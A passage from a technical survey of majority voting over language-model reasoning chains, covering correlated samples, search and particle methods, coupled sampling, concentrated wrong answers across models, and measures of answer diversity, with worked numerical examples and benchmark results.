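Unlike the between-question correlation, this one arises within a single question, so it does reduce the effective number of votes. With $g$ separately drawn prefixes and $m$ endings for each, the effective number is

$$\frac{gm}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Suppose half of the prefixes lead to the correct answer 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. The correlation in correctness between two chains that share a prefix is then 0.375. Sixteen chains with separate prefixes are equivalent to 16 independent votes, four prefixes with four endings each to 7.5, and 16 endings of one prefix to 2.4.

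The loss from sharing a prefix depends on how much of the reasoning the prefix fixes. *The Path of Least Resistance* (2026) drew 40 chains per question from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and found that on 125 of the 500 MATH-500 problems, all 40 began with the same 32 tokens. A vote among chains that shared their first 256 tokens scored 89.2% with fewer than half of the samples, compared with 89.8% for all 40. The opening of a solution often only restates the problem, so sharing it causes little loss.

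Text later in a chain has more effect on the final answer. When *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need* (2025) regrew endings from successive points in incorrect chains, the success rate fell substantially as the kept portion grew longer. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) kept the first 75% of each chain and sampled one new ending. Across 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the new ending repeated wrong answers between 14% and 62% of the time and correct answers between 45% and 96% of the time, with a higher rate for correct answers in every combination.

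Iwase and colleagues use this difference by giving extra weight in the vote to answers that reappear. Their method typically matched the accuracy of ordinary voting with 4.6 times fewer tokens. They also prove that, with two possible answers, it can find the correct one even when the model is right less than half the time.

That proof takes the return rates as given. If the program cut every chain after the same number of tokens, the original and regrown endings would be interchangeable, so changes from right to wrong would be exactly as common as changes from wrong to right. The two-answer threshold would go back to one half, so any gain below that threshold must come from something else, such as cutting each chain at a fraction of its own length. With more than two answers, the extra weight can help even with a fixed cut, because the leading wrong answer may come back less often than the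 correct one.

The same symmetry shows that branching alone does not favour any answer. If every prefix gets the same number of endings, each answer's expected share of the votes stays equal to its probability, and only the random error grows. Search methods can also shift the expected shares because they copy prefixes selectively.

### Beam search and reward-guided search

Ordinary beam search keeps only the most probable partial texts, so the beam easily fills with near-duplicates, such as two versions of a sentence that differ in one minor word. Majority voting then gives each surviving text one vote, whatever its probability. If a beam of five holds one text with a probability of 0.3 and four with 0.01 each, all five count equally, so the vote count no longer estimates the model's answer distribution.

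Reward-guided search ranks partial solutions with a second model, called a process reward model, which scores each step. *Every Rollout Counts* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of beam search that divides $N$ continuations equally among the $N/M$ best candidates, so each gets $M$. With 16 continuations and $M=4$, the search keeps four candidates each round. If all four share the same first step, all 16 chains in the next round will share it too. Diverse verifier tree search limits this by dividing the candidates into separate groups and keeping the best one in each.

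Reward-balanced search, or REBASE, is less abrupt. As *Inference Scaling Laws* describes it, the method first samples $N$ opening steps and scores them. If $B$ solutions remain unfinished, candidate $j$ with score $R_j$ receives

$$W_j = \operatorname{round}\left(B\,\frac{e^{R_j/T_b}}{\sum_k e^{R_k/T_b}}\right)$$

continuations. The program samples these, scores the new steps and repeats until it has $N$ complete solutions. The temperature $T_b$ controls how strongly the method favours high scores. At 0.1, a candidate scoring 0.9 gets about 2.7 times as many continuations as one scoring 0.8.

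This copying can still be worthwhile. *Inference Scaling Laws* found that, with the 7-billion-parameter model Llemma and votes weighted by reward score, 32 REBASE solutions scored 46.8% on MATH-500, while 256 ordinary samples scored 45.5%. REBASE also levelled off at a higher accuracy on this benchmark, probably because the search produces correct answers more often than the model does alone. A vote after a search therefore tends towards the answer the search produces most often, which may differ from the one the model produces most often alone.

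### DORA's correction for crowded directions

REBASE scores candidates one at a time, so a line of reasoning with many similar candidates receives many continuations even if it is no better than another. Suppose REBASE has 16 continuations to distribute among eight candidates with equal scores, six following one line of reasoning and two following another. Each candidate gets two, so the first line gets 12 and the second gets 4. If each line counted as one unit, both would get 8.

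Wang and colleagues propose Direction-Oriented Resource Allocation (DORA) to make this correction without sorting the candidates into fixed groups. The program computes an embedding for each partial solution and the cosine similarity $S_{ij}$ of every pair. It then gives each candidate a uniqueness score,

$$\gamma_i = \frac{e^{S_{ii}/T_s}}{\sum_j e^{S_{ij}/T_s}},$$

where $S_{ii}=1$ and the temperature $T_s$ is 0.01. If $w_i$ is the candidate's share under REBASE before rounding, its new allocation is

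$$B_i = \operatorname{round}\left(N\,\frac{w_i\gamma_i}{\sum_j w_j\gamma_j}\right).$$

Suppose the embeddings are identical within each direction and very different between the two directions. Each of the six candidates in one direction then has a uniqueness score of 1/6, and each of the two in the other has a score of 1/2, so each direction gets 8 continuations before rounding. Rounding down reduces each of the six from 1.33 continuations to one and leaves each of the two with four. The directions therefore receive 6 and 8 continuations, and two are unused.

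The low temperature also makes the correction very narrow. In the same example, the correction fades quickly when candidates within a direction are slightly less similar, even with the two directions still far apart.

| Similarity within each direction | Larger direction, before rounding | Smaller direction, before rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.95 | 11.9 | 4.1 |

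At a similarity of 0.95, DORA does almost the same as REBASE. DORA's theoretical guarantee assumes that candidates in the same direction have the same score and that the uniqueness scores recover how many candidates each direction has. With real embeddings, the second assumption may not hold.

The guarantee is also weak because its two proofs use different objectives. The first maximises the chance of finding at least one correct solution when the reward scores are very uncertain. In that limit, it treats each candidate as either always right or always wrong, so a second continuation of the same candidate adds nothing. Splits of 12 and 4 or 8 and 8 are then equally good, as long as every candidate gets at least one continuation. The later proof arrives at equal treatment of directions only because it switches to a weighted sum of the logarithms of the allocations, an objective that does not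 follow from the first result.

DORA nevertheless did well in tests. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MATH-500, it scored 68.7% with 64 continuations, while REBASE scored 67.4% with 256. With the embeddings included, DORA used about 3.5 times less computation and took a quarter of the time. It also scored highest at every number of continuations from 16 to 256 on three mathematical benchmarks with three small models.

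The 64-to-256 comparison covers one billion-parameter model, guided by a reward model seven times its size. The final count weights every chain by its reward score and does not otherwise adjust for similarity. These results show that DORA allocates continuations well but leave open whether equalising directions makes a vote more reliable.

Finding one correct solution and winning a vote can require different allocations. Suppose the larger direction always leads to A and the smaller always leads to B. Both allocations find the correct answer if it is A or B, but A wins by 12 to 4 under REBASE and ties with B under an exact DORA split. If the eight candidates were independent draws, the six-to-two split is evidence that the model is more likely to take the larger direction, and DORA removes that evidence from the count. If the six all came from one step that the search had copied, the split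 mostly reflects the search.

*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) uses another correction within REBASE. When the candidates from one parent show little uncertainty, the method continues only the highest-scoring ones and reduces that parent's budget, without changing the reward scores.

### Importance weights after resampling

A program can distribute continuations unevenly and still estimate the model's answer distribution if it weights the votes to compensate. In the DORA example, if the eight candidates were independent draws, each continuation in the larger direction should count three times as much as one in the smaller. With eight continuations in each direction, the total weights would then match the original ratio of six to two.

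Particle methods extend many partial texts, called particles, in parallel and keep such weights throughout the search. *Power-SMC* (2026) is designed to sample complete texts in proportion to their original probability raised to a power $\alpha$ above 1. After each token, it multiplies a particle's weight by $p^\alpha/q$, where $p$ is the token's probability under the model and $q$ is its probability under the distribution used for sampling. *Rollout Roulette* (2025) takes its weights from a process reward model instead.

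When a few particles have most of the weight, the program resamples. It copies heavy particles, drops some light ones and makes the weights equal again. Suppose four particles have weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Standard resampling makes two copies of the first, keeps the second and keeps one of the last two at random, each with a new weight of 0.25. The first particle's copies together still weigh 0.5. Each of the light particles has an even chance of doubling its weight or disappearing. On average, every particle's descendants keep its original weight:

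$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{k \text{ copied from } i} w_k^{+}\Bigr] = w_i.$$

Here, copies represent weight, so deleting one without transferring its weight would distort the estimate. Even with this correction, the copies are not independent, because they share all the text generated before resampling.

The usual diagnostic for particle methods, the effective sample size $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, can hide this because it measures only how evenly the weight is spread. In the example, it rises from 2.9 to 4 even though one of the four texts has disappeared. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that particle methods often commit to a few lines of reasoning too soon, because reward models are overconfident about early steps.

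Even with correct weights, a vote estimates the chosen target distribution, which may differ from the model's own distribution over answers. Suppose one text with a probability of 0.3 leads to A, and ten texts with a probability of 0.07 each lead to B. An ordinary vote tends towards B, by 0.7 to 0.3. *Power-SMC* with $\alpha=2$ squares each text's probability, so A leads by 0.09 to 0.049. This target favours answers whose probability is concentrated in one text.

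Ahmadi and colleagues resample with Chopthin, which leaves the weights somewhat unequal so that more low-weight particles survive than under standard resampling. With 32 particles and a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on MATH-500, an average of 15.2 distinct chains reached the end, compared with 13.0 under standard resampling. Their method then merges chains only if they match token for token, so chains that differ by one word still count as separate votes. Each distinct chain gets one vote, and the weights are used only to break ties.

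The combined method matched or beat *Power-SMC* in 14 of 15 tests, by as much as 10.6 percentage points. But *Power-SMC* returns a single chain drawn according to the final weights, so part of the gain came from voting. When both methods used the same vote, Chopthin scored higher in nine tests, tied in two and scored lower in four. The largest gain, on GPQA with Qwen3-4B, brought accuracy to 40.4%, barely above the 39.9% of one ordinary sample. Ahmadi and colleagues did not test merging duplicates separately.

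### Coupled samples that repeat less

Samples can also depend on one another in a way that reduces repetition. *Arithmetic Sampling* (2022) maps every possible text to a segment of the line from 0 to 1 whose length equals the text's probability. The first token divides the line into segments, the second divides each of those, and so on. A uniformly random point therefore selects each text with the correct probability.

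Independent sampling chooses each point separately, so several may land close together. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *QuasiMoTTo*, space $k$ points evenly and shift them all by one random amount $\Delta$:

$$U_i = \left(\frac{i-1}{k}+\Delta\right) \bmod 1, \qquad i=1,\dots,k.$$

Each point is still uniformly distributed, so each chain on its own is an exact sample from the model. Only the relationship between chains changes, and the model can still generate them all in parallel.

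In the ten-chain example, suppose A has a probability of 0.6, B of 0.3 and C of 0.1, and each answer occupies one unbroken segment. Ten evenly spaced points would always give A six votes, B three and C one, whereas with ten independent samples A wins outright only about 80% of the time. The correlation in the earlier formula is now negative, and at −0.05, ten votes would be equivalent to about 18 independent ones.

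Even spacing also helps to find rare correct answers. If each sample has a 10% chance of being right, ten independent samples include a correct one 65% of the time. For $k$ samples that are each right with probability $p$, no method that preserves each sample's distribution can raise this chance, called coverage, above $\min(1,kp)$, which is 100% here. On four puzzle tasks, Li and colleagues came close to this limit and needed 25% to 47% fewer samples than independent sampling for the same coverage. They used models with at most two billion parameters and outputs of at most 280 tokens, and they did not measure voting accuracy.

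Amballa, Parashar and colleagues (2024), in *Quasi-random Multi-Sample Inference for Large Language Models*, found that arithmetic sampling raised self-consistency's accuracy on GSM8K by three to five percentage points. Arithmetic sampling gives the same expected vote shares as independent sampling, so any such gain has to come from how the votes combine in a finite sample.

For long chains, distance on the line may be a poor measure of how much the reasoning differs. Two solutions that use the same method can lie far apart because they begin with different words, and the chains that reach one answer may be scattered across thousands of segments. Evenly spaced points vary the wording before they vary the method, and Li and colleagues note that long reasoning would require a way to treat equivalent solutions as the same.

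## Why wrong answers agree

Reasoning chains that are sampled separately and share no text can still reach the same wrong answer. Majority voting filters out errors that are spread over many answers, but a wrong answer wins the vote if more chains reach it than any other answer.

### The collision index

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi measures how concentrated a model's errors are with the collision index, which is the chance that two wrong samples on the same question give the same answer. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the index is

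$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

In the ten-chain example, the index depends on which answer is correct. If A is correct, the wrong samples are three for B and one for C. Half of the pairs among them match, so the index is 0.50. If B is correct, the wrong samples are six for A and one for C, and the index is 0.71. The wording of the chains doesn't affect the index, just as it doesn't affect the vote.

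A model has to be right more often for the correct answer to win a large vote when its errors are more concentrated. Let $m$ be the share of the errors that fall on the most common wrong answer. The correct answer wins if its probability is above $m/(1+m)$. With many samples, the index approaches $c$, the sum of the squared shares of the wrong answers. The value of $m$ must lie between $c$ and $\sqrt{c}$, so the required success rate is between 23% and 35% at $c = 0.3$, and between 33% and 41% at $c = 0.5$.

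The index can also rise while the vote improves, because the index covers only the wrong samples. Suppose two of ten samples are correct, four misread the question and answer 12, and four contain arithmetic slips that lead to four different answers. The index is 0.21 and the vote returns 12. If more careful work fixes the slips, six samples are correct and the four misreadings remain. The index rises to 1, but the correct answer wins six votes to four.

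### Switching reasoning on and off

Reasoning models usually differ from ordinary ones in size, training data and much else, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi instead used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that have a reasoning mode that can be turned on or off without changing the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The models still wrote an average of about 1,400 tokens per answer with reasoning off, compared with 6,300 with it on, so the experiment compares shorter and longer written reasoning.

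Each model answered 1,171 questions eight times in each mode, at a temperature of 0.6. The questions came from MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond, the AIME and AMC mathematics competitions, and MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions on many subjects. The table gives the average collision index and the share of questions at risk, those where fewer than half of the samples were correct.

| Benchmark and model | Index, reasoning off | Index, on | At risk, off | At risk, on |
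|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 8B | 0.38 | 0.51 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| MATH-500, 32B | 0.30 | 0.49 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME, 8B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AIME, 32B | 0.10 | 0.19 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC, 8B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| AMC, 32B | 0.16 | 0.59 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond, 8B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond, 32B | 0.61 | 0.74 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, 8B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 21.4% | 15.0% |
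| MMLU-Pro, 32B | 0.59 | 0.77 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, this would happen about once in a thousand tries. The comparisons are not fully independent, because the two models belong to one family and answered the same questions. The individual differences are also uncertain, and four of the ten 95% confidence intervals include zero.

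The index still rose with reasoning on when Althoubi repeated the analysis using only questions on which both modes made at least two errors. He restricted the questions because those that still produce errors with reasoning on may be harder, and wrong answers may naturally coincide more on them. On MATH-500, for example, the 8B model made at least two errors on 117 questions with reasoning off but on only 25 with it on. One of the ten comparisons had too few questions left after the restriction. In the other nine, the index rose by a median of 0.124, compared with 0.133 in the full analysis.

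Althoubi also reports that reasoning cut the number of different answers the 8B model gave on MATH-500 from 522 to 339. This is weaker evidence, since a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to produce a new wrong answer. The multiple-choice results avoid this problem because both modes used every available option. If errors were spread evenly across the wrong options, the index would be 0.33 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.11 on MMLU-Pro. Even without reasoning, it was about 0.6 on both benchmarks.

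A preference for certain option letters could explain the rise. Althoubi argues that it cannot, since the weights are the same in both modes, but the same weights could produce a stronger preference in one mode than in the other. Shuffling the options in both modes would show whether letter preference explains the rise.

The share of questions at risk also fell in all ten comparisons, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%. How the errors are distributed can decide the vote only on these questions, because a correct answer with at least half of the votes wins or ties regardless. Reasoning made errors more concentrated within at-risk questions, but it left far fewer of those questions.

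The two effects largely cancelled out. Althoubi compared four reasoning models with four others, counting the two modes of each Qwen3 model separately. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. But the reasoning models started with far fewer errors, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. On GPQA-Diamond, the reasoning models gained more, 5.3 points compared with 3.5.

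When one to three of the eight samples were correct, the vote picked the correct answer less often for reasoning models (9.8%) than for the others (14.4%). The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance. Weighting votes by the models' confidence did not recover the correct answers that had been outvoted.

### Voting that lowers accuracy on most questions

When errors concentrate on the same wrong answer, voting can be less accurate than a single sample. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna drew 64 samples from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond. A 64-sample vote had lower expected accuracy than one sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen (95% confidence interval 49.5% to 63.6%) and 65.7% for Llama (59.1% to 71.7%). Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

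Both results can hold because a few large gains can outweigh many smaller losses. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time on three questions, each with one dominant wrong answer, and 60% of the time on two others. A single sample is right 36% of the time on average. A very large vote gets the first three questions wrong and the other two right, which lowers accuracy on three of the five questions but raises the average to 40%.

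The headline figures also make the harm look greater than it is. A question counts as harmed even if the model's chance of getting it right falls only from 5% to zero. The 64-sample vote was wrong about 63% of the time for Qwen and 69% for Llama, so the share of questions harmed is not much lower than the share the vote gets wrong. On most of these questions, a single sample would probably have been wrong too.

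Bahuguna next asked how much accuracy a program could gain by choosing a different number of samples for each question. When the answer key guided the choice, accuracy reached 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. These figures partly reflect hindsight, because the same samples both guided the choice and determined the score. Bahuguna estimates that the realistic gain over a single sample is 10 to 12 percentage points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

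Two simple rules that don't use the answer key gained almost no accuracy over ordinary voting. One draws eight samples and returns their most common answer if at least 75% of them agree. Otherwise it runs the full 64-sample vote. Its accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, within 0.2 points of always using 64 samples, and it used only 63% and 71% as many samples.

Bahuguna leaves this failure unexplained, and Althoubi attributes it to concentrated errors. The rule's design also explains much of it. The rule skips the 64-sample vote when six of eight samples agree, but in those cases the full vote would usually return the same answer. When fewer than six agree, the program runs the full vote, so the rule had little chance of beating it. To do better by skipping the vote, a program has to recognise questions whose most common answer is wrong.

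Agreement did not identify those questions well.

| Agreement | Qwen: questions | Qwen: vote correct | Llama: questions | Llama: vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 75% or more | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

High agreement was somewhat informative for Qwen. Llama was slightly less accurate at high agreement, but with only 35 questions in that group, this is best read as no visible difference.

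The other rule used entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. If the average entropy over four samples was low, the program returned their most common answer. Otherwise, it voted over 64 samples. This barely changed accuracy either. Bahuguna found that the average mostly reflected ordinary prose, because only one of the about 602 tokens in a chain was the answer.

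On the 69 questions set aside for this test, the data did not show that correct Qwen samples were more confident in their stated answer than wrong samples for the same question. Even samples that disagreed with the majority typically favoured their own letter over the next most likely one by odds of hundreds of millions to one. This fits the idea that the answer is already determined before the chain states it, so the differences between samples arise earlier in the reasoning.

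The study covers two small models without a reasoning mode, and Llama's single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Bahuguna tried to add three reasoning models through hosted services, but one was unavailable and the others often ran out of tokens before answering. Althoubi's results provide some of the missing evidence. On the same benchmark, reasoning reduced the 8B model's share of questions at risk from 47.0% to 33.9%, which suggests that reasoning reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

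### Errors that every sample repeats

In the extreme case, every sample gives the same wrong answer to a question. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They count an error as self-consistent if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples at a temperature of 0.5 all mean the same thing. Two responses count as meaning the same thing if a separate model judges that each implies the other.

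In a comparison of nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors, which voting cannot correct, therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

The label depends on the number of samples. A model that gives one wrong answer 95% of the time has about a 46% chance of repeating it in all 15 samples, so some of these questions would get other answers in a larger sample. The other answers would rarely correct the vote, since the wrong answer would still have a large lead.

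Tan and colleagues then tested semantic entropy, which groups samples by meaning and treats a wide spread as a sign of error. They scored it by the chance that it rates a wrong answer as more suspicious than a correct one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the score was 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. The low score is almost guaranteed by definition, because when every sample agrees, the spread is zero, and no correct answer can have a smaller spread.

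A detector trained on the model's internal activations did better, scoring 0.79 on the self-consistent errors. Adding a second model's activations as it processed the same response raised the score to 0.87. The second model could help because these errors were often specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues do not establish why a model repeatedly gives a particular wrong answer, but they suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training as possible causes.

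### Agreement as a measure of confidence

Many systems use agreement to decide whether to trust an answer or pass the question to a stronger model. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this practice with 265,000 samples from GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions on GPQA-Diamond and AIME. The samples came from the same course project as the GPT-4.1 data used by Zhang, Tang and colleagues. Each student drew 50 samples for every question they ran.

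Agreement and correctness rose together in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but the relationship was weak to moderate. The rank correlation, which is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect one, ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. It was higher on AIME than on GPQA-Diamond in every comparison. AIME answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong answers can take many more values.

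GPT-4.1, the largest model, had the highest agreement on GPQA-Diamond but was not more accurate. Its agreement was at least 80% in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases on the same questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong.

The 48% figure comes from prompts that did not request worked reasoning, so it does not describe self-consistency as people normally use it. Ding tested the effect of worked reasoning only on GPT-4.1 mini. Requesting it reduced the error rate at high agreement from 39% to 28%, while average agreement hardly changed. In contrast, Althoubi found that agreement separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well with Qwen3's reasoning mode on than with it off. Whether reasoning makes agreement a better or worse guide remains unsettled.

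The students' prompts varied and the exact model versions are unknown, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with one fixed prompt and known versions. GPT-4.1 again had higher average agreement than the mini version (89% versus 82%), and both were right 48% of the time.

Some errors recurred no matter how the students worded their prompts. On 28% of the GPQA-Diamond questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who ran them, with at least 80% agreement and no more than 30% of samples correct. A few of these questions may have errors in the answer key, which would make the models look worse than they are.

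Part of the agreement on multiple-choice questions may come from an answer's position instead of its content. For example, a model that avoids the letter D spreads its samples over one fewer option. To test this, Ding ran 48 questions, with 12 correct answers at each letter, with the options in their original order and in two random orders.

| Measure | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy, original order | 50% | 46% |
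| Majority accuracy, shuffled | 29% | 39% |
| Questions with the same majority answer in every order | 35% | 56% |
| Majority answers at letter D | about 16% | about 15% |

The models chose D less than the expected 25% of the time whether or not the options were shuffled, which is good evidence of a position preference. The fall in accuracy is less certain. For GPT-4.1 mini, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 35% to 65% before shuffling and 19% to 41% after.

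A preference for certain letters would not explain such a fall. The correct answers were spread evenly over the letters at the start, and random shuffling keeps them roughly even, so avoiding D should cause about as many errors before shuffling as after. Chance could explain the fall, as could some memory of the published order of the options.

The changing majorities matter more for voting, because 50 samples drawn with the options in their original order could agree strongly on an answer that would lose in another order. Drawing more samples from the same prompt cannot remove the position preference.

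### Narrower answers after reinforcement learning

Training may contribute to the concentration. Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check, which makes successful responses more probable. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training, using 32 samples per question on five mathematical benchmarks. They calculated the entropy of the final answers, which is 0 if every sample gives the same answer and grows as the answers spread out.

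Answer entropy fell and accuracy rose in every comparison. For ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66 while accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. For a 32-billion-parameter model, entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61 and accuracy rose from 43.0% to 61.3%.

Higher accuracy alone can reduce entropy by this much. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 50% and five wrong answers have 10% each, giving an entropy of 1.50. If training raises the correct answer to 80% and leaves 4% for each wrong one, entropy falls to 0.82. The errors are as scattered as before, and the chance that two of them match is still 20%.

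*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) has more direct evidence about errors. In 256 samples per question from two small Qwen2.5 models, answer entropy fell after training at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the original model almost never solved. Higher accuracy can explain less of the fall on those questions, and the paper reports that the trained model often settles on wrong answers on harder questions. Comparing a collision index for the wrong answers before and after training would properly separate the effect of higher accuracy from that of greater agreement among wrong answers.

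Wu and colleagues also found that, with at least 1,024 samples per question, the original model gave a correct answer to 163 questions for which ProRL gave none, while the reverse was true for only 36. Losing these correct answers hardly affects majority voting, because an answer that appears once in a thousand samples would not win the vote.

ProRL's token choices became less predictable (average entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52) even as its final answers became more concentrated. Agreement on an answer can therefore increase without the reasoning chains becoming more alike, so removing near-duplicate chains would not necessarily remove the agreement.

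Some developers also train a model on its own majority votes, rewarding every response that matches the most common answer. This can correct wrong majorities, even though it rewards wrong answers whenever the majority is wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters this way and tested it on questions outside the training set. Wrong majorities became correct about three times as often as they would have from resampling alone.

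Wilson and colleagues' explanation is that each training step combines many questions. Wrong labels on different questions push the model in unrelated directions and mostly cancel out, while correct labels push it in a shared direction. In the first batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but they estimate that the combined step still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Training on true answers still gave higher final majority accuracy. They expect the method to fail where errors follow a common pattern, such as a widespread misconception.

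### Agreement in newer models

The best evidence from stronger models comes from financial questions. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 questions, mostly from professional exams. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it or reordering the options, made three variants of each kind, and scored how consistent the answers were.

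Sixty percent of the errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. Consistency is still informative, because about 90% of all results scored that high, which means high-scoring results were wrong less often than the rest.

| Consistency | Correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
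| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

A consistent answer was therefore much more likely to be right. Most errors still fell in the consistent group because most answers did. The variants also differ from ordinary self-consistency, which repeats one prompt. The closest variants repeated the question with different reasoning instructions. With those variants, the model gave the same wrong answer every time in 70% of the consistent errors.

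*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, presented each question with two different sets of documents. When a Gemini model got the first version wrong, it was 10.7 times as likely to get the second wrong; GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely. *MortarBench* attributes most of the errors to false beliefs rather than random variation.

The ratio alone cannot establish that, because it pools questions of different difficulty. The model in the earlier example, which is right 90% of the time on half of a benchmark and 10% on the other half, would have a ratio of 4.6 even with independent samples. The ratio also does not depend on whether the two wrong answers match, which is what matters for a vote.

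In a small check, Ding tested three Claude models on 48 questions from GPQA-Diamond, with ten samples per question. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent. At least eight of its ten samples agreed on 88% of the questions, but the shared answer was wrong on 36% of those. At the same level of agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time. With so few questions, the ranking of the two models is uncertain.

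The claim that voting harms a recent model on easy questions is less convincing. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, reports that a five-sample vote lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems from 78% to 74.3%, but 74.3% is not a possible score on exactly 100 questions. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 98% on the same problems. The test limited responses to 1,024 tokens and took the last number when it found no clearly marked answer, so cut-off responses and extraction errors may explain much of the result.

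On competition mathematics, wrong majorities are often much weaker. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang drew 16 samples from each of three open reasoning models on 150 recent questions. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one sample was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the samples in only 43% of cases (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%), so more than half of the errors could not have been corrected by counting the votes differently.

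Ma and Zhang then drew eight more responses from the same model and replaced the original answer only if at least five of them agreed on a different one. This rarely happened. When the original vote was wrong, the new responses usually did not agree on any answer, so most of these errors were not ones the model made consistently. Asking the model to write programs and running them worked better. With a threshold of six matching outputs, this corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and overturned no correct ones.

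Agreement estimates how likely the model is to give its most common answer again, so it is a good guide to when to stop sampling. In Ding's data, stopping once a consensus formed cut the number of samples per question from 50 to about 20 without increasing errors. But how often a consensus is correct varies too much between models and subjects to estimate from the votes alone. Anyone who relies on agreement needs to check how often the consensus is right on similar questions with known answers.

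## How to measure the diversity of samples

Samples can vary in their final answers, wording, methods or correctness. A set can score high on one measure and low on another, as happened with ProRL's token choices and final answers. A single diversity score is therefore of little use for judging a vote unless it is clear which kind of variation it measures.

The diversity of answers shows how the votes are split between the winning answer and the others. The diversity of wording can reveal copies, such as a stored response that a program returned ten times. The diversity of methods shows whether more than one line of reasoning supports an answer. Correctness labels show how often samples are wrong together, but not whether they give the same wrong answer.

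When samples are drawn independently, only the diversity of their final answers directly affects the vote. Two models with the same answer distribution have the same voting accuracy, even if one writes nearly identical reasoning chains and the other rarely repeats a method.

### Counting answers

The simplest measure is the number of distinct answers, which is three in the ten-chain example. It gives C's one vote the same weight as A's six. Two other measures take frequency into account. One is the effective number of answers, $1/\sum_a \hat p_a^2$, where $\hat p_a$ is the share of samples that end in answer $a$. The other is the exponential of entropy,

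$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_a \hat p_a \ln \hat p_a\Bigr).$$

For shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they give 2.17 and 2.45.

Ecologists use the same measures to count species and call them Hill numbers. The general formula is $\left(\sum_a \hat p_a^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}$, where a larger $q$ gives more weight to common answers. It gives the distinct count at $q = 0$, the exponential of entropy as $q$ approaches 1, and the effective number at $q = 2$. As $q$ approaches infinity, the result here approaches 1.67, which is one divided by the agreement (the largest share).

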